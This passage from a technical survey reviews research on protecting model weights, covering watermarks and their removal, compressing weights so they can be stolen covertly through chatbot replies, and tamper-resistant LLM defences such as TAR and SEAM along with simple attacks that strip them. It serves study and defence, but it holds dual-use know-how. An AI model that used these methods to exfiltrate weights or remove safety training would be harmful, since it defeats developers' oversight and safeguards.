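Against an entangled watermark, this removal method reduced the mark's success rate by 91.25% and the model's accuracy by 0.54 points. Before removal, nearly all the triggers in Xiao and colleagues' version worked in the marked network, and over 99% still worked in distilled copies, far more than in the original tests. An entangled mark can therefore survive distillation very well and still be removed with little loss of accuracy.

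As a replacement, Xiao and colleagues propose the *class-feature watermark*, which uses no stamps. The owner takes images from several unrelated categories, for example 250 pictures from another collection, and trains the network to put them all in one class. None of these pictures has an unstamped copy with a different label, so the attack has no boundary between the two to redraw. One extra training term makes the network's average response to these pictures resemble its response to ordinary ones. Another keeps the responses to these pictures close together, so that they stay clustered in a distilled copy. To check a suspect model, the owner looks for this clustering on either the chosen label or one other label that tends to appear after an attack.

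The mark largely survived in tests on five tasks with images, text and speech. In copies that had been through both distillation and the removal attack, between 64.7% and 88.7% of the answers were still bunched in this way, compared with 7 to 15% for unmarked networks. Xiao and colleagues give the minimum as 70.15%, but one of their results for CIFAR-20 is lower. The mark lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on four tasks and by 2.7 points on the fifth. But the removal attack targets a weakness that this mark was designed to avoid. Entangled watermarks had also looked hard to remove until someone designed an attack for them.

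### A chain of noise

*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and uses images of random-looking noise as triggers, to keep them as far from the task as possible. The owner hashes a secret key to make the first image, hashes that image to make the next, and so on. Each image's label is one digit of the owner's digital signature. The chain mainly prevents false claims of ownership. An impostor could adjust ordinary trigger images until a network gave the desired answers, but adjusting images in a chain would break the links between them.

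The mark withstood 15 of 16 removal attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning and pruning, on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It failed against transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network trained on something else and adapts it to imitate the marked one. Choi and colleagues write that no existing watermark withstands either transfer learning or distillation.

Some of the 15 successes may mean little, because the test for a surviving mark is lenient. On CIFAR-10, the owner can claim a network that answers only 14 of 100 triggers correctly. Choi and colleagues calculate that the chance of this happening by accident is far below one in ten million, but they assume that every digit appears equally often in the signature. Their network put 99.6% of all noise images in the same class, so the number of accidental matches is roughly the number of times that class's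 digit appears in the signature. A given digit appears at least 14 times in about one in eight random 100-digit signatures. On average, 67 of 100 triggers still worked after the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100, which is much better evidence than a narrow pass.

Nothing in the design ensures that removing the watermark would damage the model, since noise shares so little with real pictures. The watermark survives because ordinary fine-tuning leaves the network's responses to noise largely unchanged. A thief who knew the method could train the network on new noise images with random labels, but none of the 16 attacks did this.

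### Marks on language models

Owners can mark a language model by fine-tuning it to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. Researchers often call this mark a *fingerprint*. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists what can weaken these marks: filters that block the reply, changes to the prompt, further fine-tuning, distillation, and *merging*, which combines the weights of two or more models.

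Watermarks have had mixed results in recent fine-tuning tests. *EditMark* (2025) describes a mark made through targeted edits to the weights. It remained largely intact after one pass of fine-tuning. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) introduces a mark called CamoMark and tests it on Qwen, Pythia and LLaMA. At its weakest setting, the mark in Qwen survived every attack. In Pythia, it became undetectable after more than five passes over the same data, or more than one over different data. In LLaMA, it survived on one dataset, but on the other it disappeared after three passes over different data or after 40% of the weights were pruned. At double the strength, the mark survived all the fine-tuning tests. These results show how long a mark lasts, but they don't show that losing it harms the model.

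In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that removing their watermark damages the model. Before a language model picks the next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the last layer can add a fixed bias to each score. The owner adds a small random number $\Delta_i$ to the bias of every token $i$ and keeps these numbers secret. The model then uses some tokens slightly more often and others slightly less. The owner can detect the watermark in about 300 tokens of text by adding up the secret numbers of all the distinct tokens in it and checking whether the total is high.

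With the weights, the check is more direct. If $w$ is the list of original biases and $z$ the list in the suspect model, the owner computes

$$(z-w)\cdot\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-w_i)\,\Delta_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For an untouched copy, $z-w$ equals $\Delta$, and the sum is large. To lower it, the thief has to move the biases in the direction opposite to $\Delta$. But the thief doesn't know that direction, and in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to it. Only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the step's length helps. The thief therefore has to change the biases by nearly $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the owner did, leaving out constants and a slowly growing logarithm. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, and a change that large should ruin the text.

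The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the thief's best guess at the original biases is the marked biases, with an error that follows a bell curve. This fails if the owner started from a public checkpoint. It also fails for the many language models, including Llama, that have no biases in the last layer. Their biases are in effect zero, so a thief who found some there could delete them and recover the original exactly.

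The proof also measures quality by how close the biases stay to the original, so it would count even an improvement as damage if the biases moved far enough. For marks detected in text, it covers only thieves who change nothing but those biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes wouldn't help much, and leave a proof for later work. In their experiments on two models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, the strongest attack had to lower the quality score to 0 out of 100 to halve the detection rate.

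Another weakness is that this mark favours the same words in every context. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, note that attackers have already reverse-engineered marks with fixed lists of favoured words. Their own mark changes the last layer's weight matrix so that the favoured words depend on the meaning of the preceding text. Their detector identifies at least 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. They found the mark harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier marks of this kind, but they don't prove that it is hard to remove. The owner has to keep the original matrix secret, because subtracting it from the marked one reveals the mark. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

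Bakshi and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that no current watermark stays detectable after common changes to a model such as fine-tuning, pruning and merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses merging by simulating it while the owner trains the watermark, which no earlier work had done.

### A network that small changes ruin

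*MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) is meant to make almost any change to the weights destroy the model. It takes a finished network and adds neurons that cancel each other out. Suppose two extra neurons both output 2, and the next layer multiplies one by 1,000,000 and the other by −1,000,000. The results add up to zero, so the network's answers don't change. If someone changes one of those large weights by just 0.1%, the sum becomes 2,000 and drowns out everything else. The method also splits ordinary neurons into several parts with very different weights, which makes the extra pairs harder to find.

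The test used a small network that read handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Random changes of 5% to the original weights reduced accuracy by at most 0.2%. In the altered versions, accuracy began to fall when the weights changed by about one part in ten million, and changes of less than 1% reduced it to 10%, the same as guessing. Further training had a similar effect.

The fragile network gives exactly the same answers as the original, so a thief who runs the stolen file unchanged notices nothing. Szentannai and colleagues were worried about thieves who change the weights to hide where the model came from. In their scheme, the weights serve as the watermark, because nobody can change them enough to make them unrecognisable without damaging the model.

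Distillation should get round this too. Szentannai and colleagues report that distillation failed, with accuracies of 10 to 13% when the network had 36 extra neurons. But they trained new networks to imitate the hidden layers, where the extra neurons cause confusion. A thief would more naturally imitate the final answers, which the extra neurons don't affect.

The fragility is also a problem for the owner. Developers usually store large models with 16 bits per weight, and rounding to 16 bits can change a weight by 0.05% or more, which is thousands of times the change MimosaNet can tolerate.

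### Shrinking a model to steal it

A thief may have to change the weights to get them off the server. As the first section explained, limits on how fast data can leave a server could stretch a theft over years. Brown and colleagues studied how much a thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights first. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a badly damaged file and repair it later.

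The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the lists and fine-tunes the model.

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, which is what guessing would give, so nearly all the knowledge came from the stolen file. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

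The upper figure of 100-fold compression is much less certain. It rests mainly on Llama-3-70B, whose weights could be compressed to 0.1 bits each with little numerical error, but the compressed model's performance wasn't fully tested. The larger of the two Qwen models also did worse than the smaller one. At 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it had only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one.

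Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft in which the thief hides the weights in a chatbot's replies to accounts under the thief's control:

$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times s}.$$

$M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ the fraction left after compression, $E$ the data each account receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts, and $s$ the share of the data that can carry hidden content. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts, a share of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. This gives:

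| Daily replies per account | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |

For comparison, Qwen2-1.5B scored 48.4% after 28-fold compression, eight points below the original.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. They fine-tuned a similar model while penalizing correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, to make the rows look more random. This made the compressed file only about 3 to 10% larger for the same quality, which would add less than half a day to the 3.7-day theft.

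A *forensic mark*, which records where and when a copy leaked, worked better. The owner writes a 128-bit message, such as a server's location and the time, into randomly chosen weights of one layer, with an error-correcting code in case some bits change. This takes a tenth of a second, so every server can have its own mark. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens changed less than 3% of the stored bits, and the code recovered the whole message.

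That is a light test, since the thief's repair training in the compression experiment used about 800 times as much text. Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate removal. A thief with two copies could also compare them to find the marked weights, as with locks that differ from customer to customer.

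## Models built to fail when someone retrains them

Retraining is the most general attack on a locked or marked model, because it works even for a thief who doesn't know how the protection was built. Several research groups have tried to make models that resist retraining, or that break when someone attempts it. Most of this work concerns safety, not theft. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, usually after training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads them can then train the refusals away.

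### Rehearsing the attack

Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced *self-destructing models* in 2023, looking for weights from which a model learns harmless tasks as usual but makes little progress on harmful ones. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed the idea for large language models with a method called *tamper-resistant safeguards*, or TAR. In each round, TAR retrains a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next retrained copy will be less harmful. A second term in the loss keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

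TAR's protection depended on the attacker's settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a TAR-protected Llama model with 8 billion weights, which initially scored 29% on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. With the smallest of five step sizes, the score had barely changed after 510 steps. With the other four, it rose above 60% within 66 to 126 steps on average.

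### A trap made of two gradients

In SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, harmful retraining is supposed to ruin the whole model. Training always moves the weights against a *gradient*, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and $g_b$ that of the error on ordinary ones, $\mathcal{L}_b$. An attacker who takes a step of size $\eta$ against $g_h$ changes the ordinary error to about

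$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_h\cdot g_b).$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, the product $g_h\cdot g_b$ is negative and the ordinary error rises. For example, in a model with only two weights, if $g_h$ is (3, 4) and $g_b$ is (−4, −3), their product is −24. A step of size 0.01 then lowers the harmful error by about 0.25 and raises the ordinary error by about 0.24, so the model loses general ability almost as fast as the attacker makes progress on the harmful task.

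SEAM creates this opposition by training the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\mathcal{L}_{h}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

The last term is the trap. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which training pushes towards −1. The first term is *gradient ascent*, which increases the error on harmful examples, $\mathcal{L}_h$. An attacker then has to reduce the error further and takes more damaging steps in doing so. The logarithm weakens the ascent as the error grows, which helps to stop it from ruining the model before an attack. The middle term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and keeps it stable.

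Minimizing the trap term directly would require the Hessian, a table of how every part of the gradient changes with every weight. For 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. SEAM's designers instead compute each gradient at two nearby points and use the difference:

$$H\delta\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, $\delta$ is the direction of interest and $\epsilon$ is a small distance. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$, but a very small $\epsilon$ causes numerical problems. They chose $\epsilon = 0.001$.

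### Weak and strong retraining

Wang and colleagues built SEAM versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, and the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The simulated attacker had 1,000 harmful examples and took 250 training steps. The table shows averages over 20 runs on Llama-2-7B. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier run on the model's answers, and general ability is the average of four standard tests.

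| Size of the attacker's steps | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| Smallest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 times larger | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 4 times | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 5 times | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 10 times | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

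The model still refused after weak retraining. After strong retraining, it produced only stray words and punctuation, and its test scores were close to guessing. The trap term causes this collapse. With the term's weight $\beta$ at a hundredth of the usual value, the model scored 67.5% on harmfulness and 47.3% on general ability after a strong attack.

The designers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main series on Llama-2 met both conditions, but three of their other results did. Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% general ability at one step size, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% with 35.5% at another. In a test where SEAM had prepared Llama-2 for only half the categories of harm, the weakest attack using the other half produced 11.7% harmfulness with 49.7% general ability. All three models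 were far less harmful than an unprotected model after the same attack. Even before any attack, the protection reduced general ability more in some models than in Llama-2, with Llama-3.1-8B losing 6.3 points.

### Safety training, not ownership

SEAM protects a model's refusals but does not protect the model's owner against theft. A stolen copy works normally, and the thief can fine-tune it for new tasks. Wang and colleagues consider the ability to fine-tune a strength, since honest users need it too. After training on medical questions, for instance, the SEAM model scored 51.8% and the ordinary model scored 51.2%.

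An owner could not turn the trap against repair training, the attack that defeated so many key locks. The owner would have to replace the harmful examples with what a thief would train on, which is ordinary inputs with correct answers. But the trap is also supposed to destroy ordinary ability, so the two gradients become the same gradient, $g$. Its cosine similarity with itself is always 1, so no amount of training can make the two point in different directions. A small step against $g$ lowers the error by about $\eta\|g\|^2$, whatever the weights are.

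The owner of a locked model could in principle make the gradient for performance without the key oppose the gradient for performance with it, so that retraining the model to work without the key would damage its performance with the key. This would not stop a thief who lacks the key, because he cannot use the performance that is damaged. The owner therefore needs another way to obstruct retraining, either by blocking particular kinds of training or by making all training slow.

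### Blocking one task

SOPHON, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, designed, takes the first approach. The owner chooses a *restricted domain*, a task that nobody should be able to teach the model, and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{restricted}}(\phi(f_\theta))\big]+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}(f_\theta),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\phi$ a simulated round of fine-tuning and $\mu$ the weight given to the original task. The first term makes the model bad at the restricted task even *after* fine-tuning. (Non-transferable learning makes a model bad at it only beforehand.) The second term preserves the original task. Training alternates between the two, with up to 50 steps of fine-tuning in each simulation.

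The main test used an image classifier that recognized ten kinds of object with 99.6% accuracy before treatment and 96.2% after. The restricted task was CIFAR-10. After 20 passes over the training data, the untreated network reached about 85% and the SOPHON network at most 15.2%. Deng and colleagues report that a new network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so a thief who wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier would have done better to start from scratch than to retrain the SOPHON network. The result held for three ways of fine-tuning and five optimizers, and the highest accuracy after retraining among the network designs they tried was 18%.

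This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most locks, but it concerns a different problem. The network still does its original job, so a thief who wants it for that job has nothing to repair. An owner could combine SOPHON with a keyed-input lock by making plain images the restricted domain and keyed images the original one. Repair training on plain images might then fail. But the most effective attack on such locks trained a substitute key without changing the network's weights, and SOPHON's simulated attackers always change the weights.

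### Slowing all training

Rosati and colleagues tested the second approach with SpecDef, which slows training on any data. The number of steps that training needs depends on how far the weights have to move and on how sharply the error surface curves. The distance is hard to increase, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. Traps that training can't escape are rare and difficult to find. That leaves the curvature. For the fastest standard methods on a well-behaved (convex) error surface, the number of steps needed is about

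$$k\approx\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}},$$

where $L$ measures the curvature, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ are the starting and final weights, and $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker will tolerate. Making the curvature 10,000 times larger makes training 100 times longer.

SpecDef increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. If a layer multiplies its input by 2, SpecDef could replace the 2 with 2,000 and insert another layer that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but the error is now extremely sensitive to the second number. The curvature in that direction is a million times larger, so training has to use steps a million times smaller to remain stable. Steps that small can disappear in rounding. In a real network, SpecDef does this to selected weight matrices by increasing their largest *singular values*, the factors by which a matrix stretches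 its inputs most. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. MimosaNet's cancelling neurons produce a similar fragility.

An informed thief can undo the change. In the example, the thief only has to multiply 2,000 by 0.001 and put back a single layer. Rosati and colleagues prove a much more general result: for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed by enlarging the model, and the increase is only proportional to the model's size. They recommend such methods against accidental misuse, which they distinguish from security against motivated attackers. A model thief is a motivated attacker. Their analysis also leaves out attackers with the resources for distillation, which avoids the obstacle altogether.

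### Attacks that need no retraining

A model defended against fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to easier attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two simple, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning, mainly against the defences SEAM and TAR. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered, as ranges across three sets of requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

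| Defence | Answered before the attack | Answered under the strongest attack | MMLU before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 5–13% | 86–99% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 28–62% | 47.4% |

SEAM lost most of its protection. TAR kept more, though its worst figure was 77% in another set of results in the same paper, and it had lowered the model's general knowledge score by 20 points. Three other defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, also remained vulnerable.

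Kuo and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning attack, and their result is hard to reconcile with the SEAM paper. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of requests against SEAM and 76.6% against the ordinary model, meaning SEAM gave almost no protection. They trained their own version of SEAM on different data, so the result may partly reflect how sensitive the method is to its settings. Such disagreements are common. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite that covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, points to differences in attacks, assumptions and measures between studies.

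The SEAM paper had already reported a closely related weakness. An attack without fine-tuning succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the unprotected Llama-2. Further training on more varied refusals cut SEAM's rate to 36%. Kuo and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which simulates one of their attacks during training. It lowered success rates by roughly 10 to 20 points in most cases but never closed the gap. They believe these defences fail because the harmful knowledge is still in the weights and the training only suppresses its use. Locks that leave a complete network in the file have the same weakness.

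### Removing a skill afterwards

If suppressed knowledge is too easy to recover, a developer might delete it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that removes one ability from a finished model, withstands attack and leaves related skills intact. They tested methods on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods met all three requirements.

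Editing every layer of Qwen3-8B reduced its Perl performance slowly at first and then suddenly. Within six training steps, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4%. Such edits were hard to stop in time, and many damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before they had eliminated its ability to write Perl. Editing a single layer was easier to control and cleanly removed at least half of the Perl performance in all five runs. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

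A model can also appear to have lost knowledge that it still has. One model refused all 159 geography questions, but Proud and Fram then showed it possible answers one at a time and asked whether each was right. When the true answer was among them, the model picked it out 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model. Trying to find and delete only the weights behind a particular fact did not clearly work better than untargeted edits. As a next step, Proud and Fram suggest using entanglement, as the strongest watermarks do, to bind refusals into the computations that a task depends on, so that removing the refusals damages the skill.

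### Never learning it

Leaving knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on it from scratch. A keyword filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the total. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The stricter version removed them all. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

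The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This was over ten times more than the safeguards added after training, which O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison, could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

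Filtering removes facts but not the ability to use them. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could keep the missing knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users access. The database would then work much like a withheld piece, since a thief who took only the weights would get a model that had never learned the material. This protects only knowledge that fits in a database, not the skills that make up most of a model's value.

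Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

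| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and DETER | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

General ability fell only slightly. In the largest model, the error on general text was 0.01 higher than without any filtering, about a 1% increase in perplexity. The error on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine, rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 from filtering alone.

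Even with a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 16 books' worth of text and 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining. Every model caught up within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* seem to have resisted retraining far longer, but that study tested answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical papers. Such prediction depends partly on style, which a model can probably pick up quickly. In DETER's own tests on medical questions, the largest model still did worse than the filtered one when the attack ended. It is unknown whether the increase keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

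### The thief's backup

A thief can copy a self-destructing model before retraining it and, if the retrained model collapses, start again from the copy. A security chip that erases its key when someone opens the casing works similarly, but it holds the only copy of the key that the thief can reach, so one mistake ends the attack on that chip.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a collapsed model. They trained one on 10,000 examples, using 50 times as much computation as the original attack, and its general ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. They conclude that recovery is infeasible for typical attackers. That is true of the collapsed model, but an attacker with a backup of the original would have no reason to repair it.

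Each collapse therefore costs the thief one attempt. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of success is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $50 and has a 1% chance of success, a thief would spend about $5,000 on average to succeed, very little compared with the cost of training a large model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The thief can also run many attempts at once, and each failure helps narrow down the settings. With Llama-3.2-3B, only one of the five step sizes in the SEAM tests got past the designers' threshold, but a thief with a backup of the model could find it in at most five tries.

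A thief can't restore missing knowledge from a backup, because every copy of the file lacks it. The thief has to supply the data and pay for the training, even on the attempt that succeeds. To make a collapse permanent, the owner would have to stop the thief from copying the file in usable form, for example by encrypting the weights whenever they are outside a chip's trusted execution environment (TEE), which would erase the key after a failed check. The chip would then protect the model, and the model would not need to destroy itself.

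## What cryptography can and cannot guarantee

Many of the protections described so far failed because a thief could separate the check from the model. Cryptographers have long studied the general form of this problem: whether a program can be rewritten so that even someone who can read all of its code cannot take it apart. They work with exact definitions and proofs, so a positive answer would give much stronger assurance than a protection's having survived a few attacks.

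### A sealed box made of software

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it computes the same thing but hides how. Software companies do this informally, for example by renaming variables and adding branches that lead nowhere. Cheng and colleagues think these informal methods only delay a dedicated team of reverse engineers.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) sets out what a provably secure obfuscation method would have to achieve. It would turn a program $P$ into a program $O(P)$ that gives the same output for every input and isn't vastly larger. It would also make $O(P)$ a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything someone can efficiently work out from the code, they could also efficiently work out by sending inputs to $P$ and reading the outputs.

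If the file of a model that answers only inputs with a valid token were a virtual black box, a thief who had it would be no better off than a customer who can only send requests, and so could not remove the token check. The thief could still copy the file, because an obfuscated program can't prevent its own copying, as Vitalik (2026) points out in *Obfuscation*. But every copy would need a token for each input, so the owner would lose little.

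### Why no method works for every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no such method can work for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs that contain the same two secrets, a password $\alpha$ and a reply $\beta$, both random 40-digit numbers.

- Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise.
- Program $D$ takes another program as its input and runs it on $\alpha$. It outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$, and 0 otherwise.

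Someone who can only send inputs to $C$ and $D$ will see nothing but zeros, because getting any other output requires guessing a 40-digit number. They can't tell $C$ from a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of $C$ and $D$ can give $C$ to $D$ as input. $D$ then runs $C$ on $\alpha$, gets $\beta$ and outputs 1. Given the always-zero program instead, $D$ would output 0. Obfuscating $C$ doesn't help, because the obfuscated version must still output $\beta$ on input $\alpha$. The code therefore always reveals something that the inputs and outputs don't.

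To get the same result for one program, Barak and colleagues combined $C$ and $D$, with a switch that selects between them. But a program with a fixed input length may be unable to take in its own obfuscated code, which can be much longer. They solved this by having $D$ give out an encrypted copy of $\alpha$ and perform single logical operations on encrypted bits. The user can then work through $C$ one operation at a time without seeing $\alpha$.

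In the strongest version of the result, anyone with a working copy of the program can recover its entire original source code, while someone limited to inputs and outputs learns practically nothing. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program occasionally gives wrong outputs. Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs doesn't help much either. If factoring large numbers is hard, as most experts believe, some threshold circuits of fixed depth can't be obfuscated. Each gate in such a circuit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough, so the circuit is much like a simple neural network with a fixed number of layers.

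Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived. Nobody has shown that an ordinary image classifier or language model behaves like it, so obfuscation might still be possible for useful kinds of model. The proof rules out a general tool that an owner could rely on to obfuscate any program.

### A weaker guarantee

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). It concerns two programs $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that give the same output for every input. After obfuscation,

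$$i\mathcal{O}(C_0)\approx i\mathcal{O}(C_1),$$

which means that no efficient test can tell which of the two a file came from. For example, one program might compute $(a+b)^2$ and the other $a^2+2ab+b^2$, with some padding to make them equally long. Nobody could then tell from the obfuscated file which formula the programmer had used.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO, because iO covers only programs that give the same output for every input, and $C$ and the always-zero program differ on $\alpha$. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve iO. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes one method, which is to list all programs of the same size that compute the same function and output the first in alphabetical order. Obfuscating $C_0$ and $C_1$ would then give identical files. The difficulty is doing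 this in a reasonable time.

iO hides a program's weights if some version of the program conceals them, even if nobody knows how to write that version. Nobody can tell that version and the ordinary one apart once both are obfuscated, so obfuscating the ordinary version must conceal the weights too. If every version gives the weights away, iO doesn't protect them.

### Assumptions and costs in late 2026

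For years, every proposed iO scheme needed an assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first scheme to rely only on problems with a long history. It makes four assumptions. The first two are that *learning with errors* (LWE), which ArrowCloak's designers wrongly claimed as the basis of their scheme, and its relative LPN, in which most of the errors are zero, are hard to solve. The third is that a very simple kind of random-number generator is secure. The fourth, SXDH, is that in certain groups, normally built from elliptic curves, nobody should be able to tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element when given $g^x$ and $g^y$ for secret $x$ and $y$.

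SXDH now looks like the weakest of the four assumptions. A large quantum computer would break it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't say which kind. According to Tangermann (2026), the New York Times reported that it was elliptic-curve cryptography. It is unclear whether the weaknesses extend to the special curves that SXDH needs. If they do, the 2020 theorem is still true but no longer provides a secure obfuscator.

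Other schemes avoid elliptic curves. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several that are meant to resist quantum computers. Many of them rely on assumptions related to LWE. In November, Anthropic shared new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind LWE. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers concluded that the results strengthen the case for ordinary, unstructured lattices. But *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) needs two assumptions besides LWE, one of which is new in that paper. These newer assumptions have had much less scrutiny than LWE.

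Obfuscation takes too much time and storage to be practical. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with four bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If those are four input bits, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs. Its owner could instead publish a list of the 16 outputs, which would hide the circuit's workings perfectly and take up almost no space.

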